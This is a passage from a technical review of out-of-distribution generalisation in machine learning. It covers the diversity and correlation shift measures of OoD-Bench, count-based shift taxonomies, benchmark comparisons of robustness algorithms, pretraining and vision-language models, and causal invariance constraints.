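1. They draw equal numbers of examples from the training and test data, with every class equally common, and train a network to predict which dataset each example came from. The network receives the label as well as the image, so it can use a colour whose relation to the label has changed.
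2. They take the network's eight-dimensional features and estimate their density in each dataset. Kernel density estimation does this by placing a small bell curve on every example and adding the curves up.
3. They draw 10,000 points from the density of the two datasets combined. A point counts towards D_div if either dataset's density there is below 10⁻¹², and towards D_cor if both exceed 5 × 10⁻⁴.
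4. They average the quantities inside the integrals over these points, dividing each by the density that produced the point. Bayes' rule gives p(y | z) from separate density estimates for each class.

In a check on coloured digits, the estimator separated the two shifts. Adding blue to the test digits gave a D_div of 0.93 and a D_cor of zero. Changing only the link between colour and label left D_div at zero and raised D_cor. MMD, computed here as a distance between the datasets, stayed at or below 0.01 for these changes in correlation, so a general-purpose distance can miss them.

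However, the estimates of D_cor were lower than the values the formula gives for colour. The table shows the results when colour agrees with the label 10% of the time in training. Its third column gives the formula's values for combinations of colour and digit shape, with the usual 25% label noise.

| Agreement in test | Formula, colour only | Formula, colour and shape | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
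| 90% | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

The close match suggests that the learned features encode shape as well as colour, though errors in the density estimates could have a similar effect. Ye and colleagues argue that core factors should hardly affect the result because their relation to the label is stable. This holds for shape alone, but not when shape is combined with colour.

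The estimate also depends on the network. On coloured digits, the smallest network gave D_cor between 0.77 and 0.83 over five random splits of the data, and the larger ResNet-18 gave 0.58 to 0.68. EfficientNet, another image network, gave 0.16 to 0.77 after 500 epochs and 0.82 to 0.98 after 4,000. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between network sizes and expect estimates to converge once a network has enough capacity. But on one split of photographs and drawings, a version of EfficientNet gave a D_div of 2.68, although the true value cannot exceed 1. *ODD* (2025), which uses a domain classifier to help predict a model's accuracy on new data, also warns that such a classifier's estimate of overlap depends on its training settings and input features, and that accurate density estimates are difficult in high dimensions.

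Balancing the classes enforces the assumption of no label shift, but it also hides any label shift in the original data. Suppose that in both datasets a spurious feature appears in 90% of examples with label 1 and 10% of the others. The share of label 1 rises from 10% in the first dataset to 50% in the second. Without balancing, D_cor would be about 0.18, even though the feature has the same distribution within each class. With balancing, both measures are zero, and an engineer who looked only at them would not know that the model needs a correction for the new label frequencies.

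The estimator also does not use causal information. If annotators adopt a new definition of a disease, the resulting change in P(Y | X) can appear as correlation shift. If the test data contain a dog breed that the training data lack, its body shape can appear as diversity shift, even though shape is a core factor.

### Estimates for image datasets

Ye and colleagues classed four of their benchmark datasets as dominated by diversity shift. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and Office-Home shows everyday objects in several styles. Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from different camera locations, and Camelyon17 has tissue images from five hospitals.

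They classed three others as dominated by correlation shift: the coloured digits and modified versions of CelebA and NICO. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and the spurious attribute is the person's sex. The NICO task is to tell animals from vehicles, and the spurious attribute is the setting. They also measured ImageNet-V2, a newer test set that closely resembles the original ImageNet photographs.

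The original estimates used the same density thresholds for every dataset. According to the *OoD-Bench* code repository, these thresholds may not suit other data. The repository adds a calibration step that keeps both measures near zero when two samples come from the same distribution. The recalibrated values use the original formulas.

| Dataset | D_div, 2022 | D_cor, 2022 | D_div, recalibrated | D_cor, recalibrated |
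|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| Office-Home | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Coloured digits | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| CelebA | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| NICO | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

Most datasets stay near one axis, but Office-Home no longer has a dominant shift. It is also less surprising that most datasets are near an axis because the two measures can sum to at most 1, so a dataset with a D_div of 0.98 can have a correlation shift of at most 0.02.

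Ye and colleagues list how many images they put in each group of NICO and CelebA, so their estimates can be checked on real photographs. In their version of NICO, animals make up about 4% of the training photographs taken on snow or a beach, and 90% of the test photographs taken there. In forests and on grass, the share of animals falls from 96% in training to 10% in test. Applying the formula to these counts gives D_cor = 0.86, more than three times the published estimate. For CelebA, the counts give 0.44, compared with an estimate of 0.29. The estimates correctly show that correlation shift dominates, but they understate its size and would be a poor basis for ranking datasets by severity.

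An extended version from 2025, OoDBench+, changes the formula for D_cor. According to the updated *OoD-Bench* repository, D_div and D_cor now sum to the squared Hellinger distance between the two joint distributions of label and spurious factor:

D_div + D_cor = ½ ∫ Σ_y (√p(y, z) − √q(y, z))² dz

Over S this integral equals D_div, so the new D_cor must be the part over T. The new D_cor is 0.4 for the reversal of colours from 90% to 10% agreement, where the old formula gives 0.8. It is also 0.4 for the day and night photographs, although their labels are unrelated to the time of day. It therefore includes changes in how common a feature is, which the old formula left out.

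The update also merges the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-V2 into 400, since each class has very few images. Its estimated correlation shift is now 0.06. In 2022, Ye and colleagues used the earlier estimate of 0.49 to help explain why networks lose accuracy on images that closely resemble their training data. That explanation is now much weaker, even allowing for the change of formula.

### Sixteen algorithms on two groups of datasets

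Ye and colleagues trained ERM and 15 other algorithms on the seven benchmark datasets. They followed DomainBed's tuning procedure but used a smaller network, ResNet-18, for every dataset except the coloured digits.

Model selection varied by dataset. For PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, they used held-out data from the training domains. For Camelyon17 and NICO, they used a separate validation domain that matched neither the training nor the test domain. For coloured digits and CelebA, they used test-domain data, as in DomainBed's oracle selection, so the results for correlation shift are partly a best case.

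An algorithm scores +1 on a dataset if its mean accuracy is above ERM's standard error bar, −1 if it is below, and 0 if it is inside. Its score for a group of datasets is the sum of its scores on those datasets. The table gives percentage accuracies for ERM and ten of the other algorithms.

| Method | Diversity datasets, average | Score | Coloured digits | CelebA | NICO | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
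| ERM | 70.5 | 0 | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 | 0 |
| RSC | 71.1 | +2 | 28.6 | 85.9 | 74.3 | −1 |
| MMD | 69.7 | +2 | 50.7 | 86.0 | 68.9 | −1 |
| SagNet | 70.4 | +1 | 30.5 | 85.8 | 69.8 | −2 |
| IGA | 70.2 | 0 | 29.7 | 86.2 | 71.0 | −1 |
| CORAL | 69.5 | 0 | 30.0 | 86.3 | 70.8 | −1 |
| IRM | 70.3 | −1 | 60.2 | 85.4 | 73.3 | 0 |
| VREx | 70.0 | −1 | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 | +1 |
| GroupDRO | 68.9 | −1 | 32.5 | 87.5 | 71.0 | +1 |
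| AND-mask | 69.2 | −2 | 27.2 | 86.2 | 71.2 | −2 |
| DANN | 69.6 | −2 | 24.5 | 86.0 | 69.4 | −3 |

No algorithm scored above ERM on both the diversity and the correlation datasets. Only RSC, MMD and SagNet did so on diversity, and only VREx and GroupDRO on correlation. The other five algorithms scored between −4 and −2 on diversity and −1 or 0 on correlation. During training, RSC (representation self-challenging) suppresses the features that contribute most to a prediction, which forces the network to use others. SagNet (style-agnostic network) reduces reliance on image style.

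The scores overstate some differences and understate others. ERM's standard error on PACS rounded to 0.0, so CORAL earned +1 there for a lead of 0.1 points. MMD trailed ERM by 4.3 points on Terra Incognita, but this lowered its score by only 1, and it finished with +2. Both MMD and SagNet have lower averages than ERM over the diversity datasets. The +1 scores of VREx and GroupDRO come entirely from coloured digits, where GroupDRO led ERM by 2.6 points. IRM led ERM by 30.3 points on the same dataset and also earned +1, but it lost 1 on CelebA and finished with 0.

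The two lists of winners don't overlap, but this is weak evidence that methods have to do worse on one shift to do better on the other. Two lists picked at random from the 15 specialised methods, one of three methods and one of two, would have nothing in common 63% of the time.

Coloured digits were also the only correlation dataset with large gains. No method beat ERM on CelebA by more than 0.3 points, and only RSC beat it on NICO by more than its standard error. Adding the three scores assumes that the datasets test the same ability, which they may not. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that the best methods differ across common benchmarks of this kind, and that some of these benchmarks are not valid tests of the methods.

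The complexity of the spurious signal may matter as much as the size of the shift. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that invariance and group methods suit simple signals that shift strongly, such as the colour of a digit, better than subtle signals spread over many dimensions. Even with a simple signal, their advantage over ERM can be small. On the paper's version of coloured digits, IRM scored 72% and ERM 69% with 500 training examples, and 91% and 90% with 2,000.

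### Later uses of the distinction

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues used the two shifts to explain when it helps to average the weights of several trained networks. In *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), they decompose the expected squared error of an average of M networks approximately as

bias² + (1/M) · variance + ((M − 1)/M) · covariance

Bias is the error of the average prediction over many training runs, variance is how much predictions differ between runs, and covariance is how far two networks' predictions vary together. Under simplifying assumptions about wide networks, variance grows as test inputs move away from the training inputs. Averaging networks reduces variance, provided they make different errors. Correlation shift increases bias, which averaging leaves unchanged because every network has learned the same misleading relation. This agrees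 with the experiments, in which averaging had the best results at the time on DomainBed's real datasets but failed on coloured digits. However, inputs unlike anything in training can also add to bias, so averaging does not remove all the error from diversity shift.

Chen, Hu and colleagues found that the amount of each shift varies between pretrained networks as well as between datasets. In *Explore and Exploit the Diverse Knowledge in Model Zoo for Domain Generalization* (2023), they computed versions of both shift measures for the features of 35 pretrained networks. On Terra Incognita, D_div ranged from 0.21 to 0.89, and some networks had substantial correlation shift, although OoD-Bench estimated none. They used a different density estimate, a single Gaussian per domain, so their numbers are not directly comparable with those in OoD-Bench. But the variation among the 35 networks doesn't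 depend on that comparison, and it suggests measuring shift in the features of the model an engineer intends to use.

Ye and colleagues left open whether any algorithm could do well under both shifts. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that its gradient-matching method does so on DomainBed, ranking first or second on the real datasets. The paper selected models using test-domain data, so the result does not yet show that the method works without such data.

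Researchers have also applied the distinction to other problems. *ShiftKD* (2023) uses it to test knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) applied it to tabular data but did not test correlation shift. They removed connected regions from the middle of 40 regression datasets, used an automated search to make the gaps progressively harder, and tested models on the missing regions. A model built from smooth curves lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a popular method based on decision trees (p = 0.006).

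The meaning of diversity shift has changed since Ye and colleagues defined it. Ramé and colleagues equate it with any change in P(X), so it includes the day and night photographs, which have a D_div of zero under the original definition. Dimitriadis and colleagues illustrate it with a region of values missing for two inputs that both determine the label. The original definition excludes that case because it assumes that every value of the core factors occurs in both training and test data.

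## Shifts in how labels and attributes are combined

OoD-Bench uses a trained network to infer spurious features from images. If a dataset records an attribute of each example, such as an object's colour or the hospital that took a scan, an engineer can instead count how often each value occurs with each label. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) defines shifts as changes in these counts.

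Their framework splits the joint distribution of the input X, the label Y and the attribute A into two parts:

P(X, Y, A) = P(Y, A) · P(X | Y, A)

The joint distribution of labels and attributes, P(Y, A), can change between training and test, while the distribution of inputs given both, P(X | Y, A), stays fixed. For example, red hearts may be much rarer in one dataset but look the same in both. This assumption excludes changes in how annotators assign labels. It also excludes a new scanner, unless the scanner is one of the attributes. In the test data, every combination of label and attribute is equally common.

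### Three tables of counts

Wiles and colleagues illustrate the shifts with dSprites, a set of artificial images of ellipses, hearts and squares, to which they added colours. Shape is the label and colour is the attribute. The counts below are invented but follow the study's procedure.

Under spurious correlation, the attribute and label go together in training but are independent in the test. Here, 900 images pair each shape with its own colour, and nine more cover every combination once:

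| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipse | 301 | 1 | 1 |
| Heart | 1 | 301 | 1 |
| Square | 1 | 1 | 301 |

Without the nine extra images, nothing in the data would show whether the task was to recognise shape or colour.

Under low-data drift, some attribute values are rare in training, whatever the label:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipse | 150 | 150 | 3 |
| Heart | 150 | 150 | 3 |
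| Square | 150 | 150 | 3 |

Unseen data shift is the extreme case, in which some values never occur in training. At least two others must occur, so that a model has a chance to learn that colour doesn't matter:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipse | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Heart | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Square | 150 | 150 | 0 |

Spurious correlation and unseen data shift roughly match the correlation and diversity shifts of OoD-Bench.

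The counts also limit what reweighting can do. For the weighted training data to match the test data, each blue image in the low-data table needs 50 times the weight of a red one. In the table for spurious correlation, two-thirds of the total weight would fall on the six images with unusual colours, which a large network can memorise. In the last table, no weighting can make up for the missing blue images.

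A dataset can also lack certain combinations even though every shape and every colour occurs. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, call this compositional shift. Their method assumes that each attribute contributes a separate term to a score for the image. If blue squares are missing, their score then follows from combinations that do occur:

score(blue square) = score(red square) + score(blue ellipse) − score(red ellipse)

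The method trains a classifier with this additive form to predict all the attributes together, then adjusts it for the new combinations. Mahajan and colleagues prove that it can extrapolate to certain new combinations, but the proof depends on the additive form.

### Which methods helped under which shift

Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six image datasets. Four datasets show simple shapes or toys. The other two are Camelyon17, which has tissue images, and iWildCam, which has wildlife photographs from fixed cameras. The methods included network architectures, data augmentation, pretraining, and domain generalisation methods such as IRM, CORAL and DANN. The baseline was a ResNet, a standard image network, trained with extra sampling of rare examples, so it differed slightly from plain ERM.

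| Shift | Best on average | Also helped |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Learned augmentation | Pretraining, ImageNet augmentation |
| Low-data drift | Pretraining | Learned augmentation, ImageNet augmentation, most domain generalisation methods |
| Unseen data shift | Pretraining, ImageNet augmentation | DANN, learned augmentation, other standard augmentations |

Pretraining here means starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet augmentation consists of random crops and colour changes. For learned augmentation, Wiles and colleagues trained a generative network, based on CycleGAN, to change one attribute of an image and keep the rest the same. This network can turn a red ellipse into a blue one, which helps fill the sparse cells of the first table. But it needs attribute labels, and it cannot learn to turn objects blue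 if the training data contains no blue objects.

Results differed greatly between datasets, which the averages do not show. Pretraining worked best for unseen data on the artificial datasets, but augmentation or DANN worked best on Camelyon17. On iWildCam, the best models were a vision transformer and a simple fully connected network. Pretraining also did not help under spurious correlation on Camelyon17. Changing colours at random was essential on two of the artificial datasets but harmful on Camelyon17.

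The choice of label can also affect how much methods differ in performance. When Wiles and colleagues made colour the label in dSprites and withheld some shapes, every method was almost perfect. When they made shape the label and withheld a colour, the methods differed. The type of shift was the same in both cases, but recognising a colour in a new shape is easier than recognising a shape in a new colour. They concluded that nobody could choose the best method in advance from the dataset alone.

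### Four types of subpopulation shift

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, classify shifts similarly but add changes in label frequencies. Their four types are spurious correlation, attribute imbalance (low-data drift), attribute generalisation (unseen data shift) and class imbalance. Class imbalance produces low counts across a row of the count table, while attribute imbalance produces them down a column.

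They derive the types by dividing an input into core features x_c and an attribute a, and applying Bayes' rule:

P(y | x) = [P(x_c | y) / P(x_c)] · [P(a | y, x_c) / P(a | x_c)] · P(y)

Only the first factor should stay the same. Suppose that 90% of the cats and 10% of the dogs in a training set appear indoors, regardless of their core features. In the training data, an indoor setting then multiplies the odds of "cat" by 0.9/0.1 = 9, even if setting and animal are unrelated in the test data. Class imbalance also distorts the last factor. If the training set contains ten cats for every dog, the odds of "cat" are ten times higher than with equal numbers.

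Yang and colleagues also use the middle factor to explain attribute imbalance, but this explanation is less convincing. If the attribute is independent of the label, the factor equals 1 for both common and rare values, and the best predictor doesn't change. The harm must come from having too few examples with the rare value to learn good features.

Their study compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training more than 10,000 models. They measured accuracy in the worst group, where a group is usually a combination of label and attribute. In the main comparison, the algorithms had no attribute labels in either training or validation. The table gives some of the results, in percentages. GroupDRO here raises the loss weight of the worst class, since it has no attribute labels to form finer groups. DFR and CRT first train a network in the usual way and then retrain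 its classifier on balanced data.

| Dataset | Shifts present | ERM | GroupDRO | DFR | CRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation, both imbalances | 69.1 | 73.1 | 89.0 | 76.3 |
| CelebA | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 57.6 | 68.3 | 73.7 | 69.6 |
| MIMICNotes | Class imbalance | 80.4 | 83.7 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| CheXpert | Both imbalances | 41.7 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 74.6 |
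| MultiNLI | Attribute imbalance | 66.4 | 64.1 | 63.8 | 65.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Attribute imbalance | 68.6 | 67.4 | 67.1 | 68.1 |
| ImageNetBG | Attribute generalisation | 76.8 | 76.4 | 74.4 | 78.2 |
| Living17 | Attribute generalisation | 27.7 | 31.1 | 26.3 | 31.1 |

The algorithms consistently improved on ERM under spurious correlation and class imbalance. They brought little improvement under attribute imbalance, which is not surprising when they have no access to the attribute. For attribute generalisation, several methods gained more than three points on Living17, and one reached 33.1%, but none made a comparable gain on ImageNetBG. Yang and colleagues conclude that there has been no progress on attribute generalisation, which is too strong for Living17.

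To find out where the gains came from, they rebalanced the training of the feature extractor and of the classifier separately. These are the average changes relative to ERM, in percentage points:

| Shift | Feature extractor rebalanced | Classifier rebalanced |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 | −0.4 |

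Under spurious correlation and class imbalance, ERM had apparently learned useful features but combined them badly. Under attribute imbalance, only better features helped, as expected if a shortage of examples causes the harm. Neither kind of rebalancing helped with attribute values absent from training.

Model selection mattered almost as much as the algorithm. On six datasets, choosing the model with the best worst-class accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points on average, compared with choosing on the test measure itself. Choosing by overall accuracy lowered it by 15.0 points. Worst-group accuracy is also an imperfect goal, because models that scored higher on it tended to have lower precision in their worst class. In a medical test, lower precision would mean that a larger share of the flagged patients were false alarms.

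### Pretraining when the test data contain nothing new

Wiles and colleagues attribute the benefit of pretraining to better features, but this does not explain why the benefit varies. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, argue that the benefit depends on whether the test data contain anything new. Night photographs are new to a model trained only on daytime ones. Test data that reverse the training data's link between animals and settings contain nothing new if every combination occurred in training.

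Their argument starts from logistic regression with weights w and labels y = ±1. The gradient of the loss on one example is

−y · x / (1 + exp(y wᵀx))

which is a multiple of the input x. Suppose that x₂ measures darkness and is zero in every training photograph. Training then never changes the weight w₂, which keeps its value from pretraining. In the directions where training inputs do vary, gradient descent ends at the same weights from any starting point, as long as the loss has a minimum and the learning rate is suitable. Pretraining can therefore change the model's predictions for night photographs but not for daytime ones.

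Deep networks do not satisfy these conditions, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea on modified ImageNet photographs. They measured effective robustness, the amount by which a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds the accuracy expected from its performance on the original data. Pretraining gave almost no effective robustness when they linked a colour tint to the label or changed the class frequencies, but a substantial amount when the test images had an unfamiliar tint or were upside down.

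The same contrast appeared on existing test sets. Some of the 55 pretrained models tested did much better than expected on sketches of ImageNet objects, but none exceeded expectations by more than 1.8 points on ImageNet-V2, whose photographs closely resemble ImageNet's.

This appears to conflict with two other findings, but the studies used different measures. Wiles and colleagues found that pretraining helped under spurious correlation, and Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rose consistently with larger pretraining datasets. Both measured accuracy itself, whereas effective robustness leaves out any gain that comes from a model being better in general. Pretraining can raise accuracy on all kinds of images and still leave the model relying on a spurious feature. Low-data drift is harder to classify because rare values are not strictly new, but a network with only a few examples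 of them may have to extrapolate almost as much as if it had none.

Pretraining can also reduce the amount of data needed to remove a bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model to recognise hair colour using 64 balanced photographs. This model was more robust than one fine-tuned on all of CelebA, where hair colour is associated with sex. The small set lacked variety, but pretraining had already given the model some ability to handle unfamiliar faces.

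### Several shifts at once

A real dataset may have a different shift in each attribute. In iWildCam, for example, test photographs come from new camera locations, and some animals are much rarer than others. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested 26 algorithms on combinations of shifts, training more than 100,000 models.

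The study used five datasets with recorded attributes: dSprites, two other sets of simple objects, CelebA, and DeepFashion, which shows clothing. Each dataset was given a label and three attributes. Applying one of the three shifts to one attribute gives nine cases, applying two different shifts to two attributes gives 18, and applying all three gives six. That makes 33 cases per dataset, or 165 pairs of training and test data across the five. Three real-world datasets, iWildCam, Camelyon17 and fMoW (satellite images), brought the total to 168.

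Combined shifts were harder than single ones on average, but their difficulties were not additive. Spurious correlation was the hardest shift, and adding low-data drift or unseen data to it barely lowered accuracy. Spurious correlation alone was harder than the other two shifts together. Jeon and colleagues made this comparison only on dSprites and CelebA, the datasets for which they could keep the training sets about the same size.

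The table shows average accuracies in percentages, with and without ImageNet pretraining. The controlled datasets are the five with constructed shifts.

| Method | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pretrained | Real, from scratch | Real, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| ResNet50 | 60.1 | 82.6 | 52.6 | 67.8 |
| Standard augmentation | 69.8 | 83.7 | 51.2 | 68.3 |
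| De-biasing | 64.7 | 77.8 | 47.9 | 61.5 |
| Worst-case generalisation (GroupDRO, BPA) | 61.6 | 78.5 | 44.3 | 63.3 |
| Single-domain generalisation | 63.2 | 80.7 | 53.4 | 67.8 |
| IRM and CausIRL | 60.5 | 81.0 | 47.6 | 63.9 |

Pretraining had by far the largest effect. On the controlled datasets, where all the specialised methods used ResNet18, it improved that network's results by 19 points. Standard augmentation added another two points, while every other family of methods averaged below the pretrained baseline.

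Jeon and colleagues conclude that standard augmentation also performs best on real-world data, but their results only weakly support this. Augmentation scored below both ResNets without pretraining. With pretraining, it beat ResNet18 by 6.6 points but ResNet50 by only 0.5. ResNet50 is probably the fairer comparison, since the augmentation methods used the same amount of memory as ResNet50 on iWildCam. A pretrained vision transformer without any special method averaged 70.9%, higher than the augmentation methods.

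The controlled training sets were also very small, mostly between about 50 and 1,600 images. The spurious-correlation set for one simple-object dataset had 65 images, so Jeon and colleagues' target of having 1% of examples break the correlation allowed one such image at most. Results at this scale may favour methods that prevent overfitting.

### Whether gains carry over between shifts

Jeon and colleagues also report that a method that helps under one shift tends to help under others, even if it was designed for only one. This seems to conflict with the view that methods are specific to a shift. Kaur and colleagues, for example, read the results of Wiles and colleagues and of OoD-Bench as showing that no algorithm performs consistently across shifts.

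The evidence that gains carry over from one shift to another comes from average gains over ResNet18 under each shift. It doesn't test whether a method's gain under one shift predicts its gain under another. Augmentation improved ResNet18 even when the training data had no shift. With so few images, a method that reduces overfitting will appear to help under every shift without correcting any particular one.

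The two claims are also partly about different things, because a method can help under every shift without being the best under each one. In the study by Wiles and colleagues, pretraining, ImageNet augmentation and learned augmentation all helped on average under all three shifts, but their ranking changed from one shift to another. Both studies therefore support the claim that the benefits of these general-purpose methods carry over between shifts.

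Gains from more targeted corrections do not carry over from one setting to another. Rebalancing the classifier added 8 to 12 points in two of the four settings that Yang and colleagues examined, and nothing in the other two. IRM beat ERM by about 30 points on coloured digits in OoD-Bench, but on the controlled datasets of Jeon and colleagues it averaged 59.8% without pretraining, below ResNet18's 62.4%.

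More recently, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, aim for one method that handles any shift. They represent three fundamental shifts as the axes of a coordinate system, which can describe a mixture of shifts without assigning a dataset to a single type. They derive the shifts from a causal account of how data arise, and their training method uses counterfactuals to address all three. They report that it outperformed leading methods on four benchmarks covering the three shifts, including CONA, a new dataset they built for the purpose. If other groups can reproduce this result, it would be evidence against the need to match methods to shifts.

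### Large pretrained models

Jeon and colleagues also tested seven vision-language models, including CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4o, without training them on the datasets. The models averaged 82.3% on the controlled datasets but only 32.2% on the real ones. On the controlled datasets, most pretrained methods beat the vision-language models under low-data drift and unseen data, but not when the training data contained a spurious correlation. One reason is that the vision-language models never saw the biased training set, so they could not learn its correlation.

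These scores depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. LLaVA-1.5 scored 49% on dSprites with one prompt and 86% with another, and Jeon and colleagues reported the best result for each model. The models also date from 2021 to 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

The low scores on real data probably reflect unfamiliar subjects more than distribution shift. Fine-tuning raised LLaVA-1.5 from 5% to 91% on iWildCam, from 51% to 95% on Camelyon17 and from 16% to 73% on fMoW. All three results exceed the smaller networks' best results. However, InstructBLIP reached only 12% on iWildCam after fine-tuning.

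Larger models are not reliably better at resisting spurious correlations. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 vision-language models without fine-tuning. It compared their accuracy on ImageNet with their worst-group accuracy on CelebA, which has one spurious attribute, and on UrbanCars, which has two. In UrbanCars, models must tell city cars from country cars when both the background and a nearby object may mislead. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 would mean the larger model or dataset always did better.

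| | ImageNet | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

When only the size of the network varied, larger versions scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet but 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars figure is an average over mixed results, as the larger model did better in 12 comparisons and the smaller in 13. Models trained on a carefully filtered dataset averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, against 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to filtering alone, although the two averages cover different models. When architectures were matched, models trained on larger and better-filtered datasets also did better.

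*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) likewise found that parameter count does not determine how well vision-language models handle corrupted images. Fine-tuning may do more than model size to counter spurious correlations. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), training on synthetic examples of some spurious correlations made models better at answering questions about real images with spurious correlations they had not seen. This result covers transfer only between spurious correlations, not to other types of shift.

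Results for robots depend on the kind of visual change. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) tested models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Its method, DILL, succeeded in 68.4% of tasks when the camera position changed, while every existing model in the comparison stayed below 11%. With sensor noise, DILL reached 68.7% and the others stayed below 50%. But the existing model OpenVLA-OFT did better than DILL when the background or lighting changed.

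## Three causal structures and the invariance each one implies

Counting combinations of labels and attributes works only if the dataset records the attribute. Many datasets record only the input, the label and the domain, and the spurious factors behind a shift may be unknown. An engineer can still impose φ ⊥ E, φ ⊥ E | Y or Y ⊥ E | φ, but these constraints conflict when label rates differ between domains. Wang and Veitch use the causal graph to decide which one to impose, and warn that the wrong choice can make a model depend more on spurious factors.

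### Counterfactual invariance

The running example is a model that screens for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages blood vessels in the retina. Nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand photographed patients' eyes, and the model's performance varied between clinics. Possible reasons included room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops. Ideally, the model would give the same answer for the same eye under any lighting.

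To state this exactly, let X(z) be the input that would have arisen if the spurious factors Z had taken the value z, with everything else unchanged. A function g is counterfactually invariant if

g(X(z)) = g(X(z′)) for all z and z′

The number of damaged vessels in a photograph meets this condition, but its average brightness does not. The invariant part of the input, X_inv, contains everything in X that Z does not affect. A function is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends only on X_inv. A constant function also qualifies, so the goal is to find the counterfactually invariant representation that best predicts the label.

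These definitions come from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021), which assumes that the dataset records Z and comes from a single domain, and derives independence constraints between the prediction and Z. Wang and Veitch treat Z as unrecorded and use differences between several domains instead. Some of their constraints look the same as the earlier ones with E in place of Z, but Veitch and colleagues call this match "essentially a coincidence". For example, if Z is a review's star rating and E is the website that published it, a predictor that should ignore the rating need not be counterfactually invariant to the website.

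### The CISA class of shifts

Wang and Veitch call their class of shifts "causally invariant with spurious associations" (CISA). A hidden variable U is a common cause of the spurious factors Z and the label Y, and domains differ only in how U is distributed:

P_e(X, Y) = Σ_u P(X, Y | u) · P_e(u)

Every causal mechanism stays the same. Suppose staff tend to leave the lights on for patients with poor eyesight. Brightness is then associated with the disease without causing it, and the strength of this association can vary between clinics.

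CISA allows fewer shifts than *Invariant Risk Minimization*, where a domain can change the mechanism behind any variable except the label, and can also change the label's noise level. Under shifts that broad, only the label's direct causes remain reliable. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, point out that this leaves nothing to predict from when the label causes every input. Under CISA's narrower set of shifts, a model can also use effects of the label that Z does not influence.

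### Three permitted graphs

Few graphs are compatible with CISA. By definition, Z affects neither X_inv nor Y, and the domain E affects only U. U has to influence the label, but it must not be a common cause of X_inv and Y. If the label causes X_inv, U must therefore act on the label directly. If X_inv causes the label, U can act on the label directly or through X_inv, but not both. Wang and Veitch prove that this leaves three families:

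- Anti-causal: E → U → Y → X_inv
- Confounded outcome: E → U → Y ← X_inv
- Confounded descendant: E → U → X_inv → Y

Each family also includes Z and the part of the input that Z affects. Other arrows, such as one from the label to Z, are optional, but any extra path they create between the domain and X_inv or Y is blocked. D-separation then gives one constraint for each family.

The retinal photographs are anti-causal because the disease damages the vessels. Y is in the middle of a chain from the domain to X_inv, so conditioning on Y separates the two, which gives φ ⊥ E | Y. Clinics may have different shares of diseased patients, but the vessels of diseased patients look alike at every clinic.

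Product reviews illustrate the confounded outcome. The input is a review's text, the label records whether any reader found it helpful, and the domains are types of product. Z is how upbeat the writer sounds. People who engage with book reviews may be more upbeat than people who engage with electronics reviews, and upbeat readers may be quicker to call a review helpful. The label is a collider between U and X_inv, so the domain and X_inv are independent unless we condition on the label, and the constraint is φ ⊥ E. Conditioning on the label would create a dependence, since a poor review that someone found helpful is more likely to come from a type of product with generous readers.

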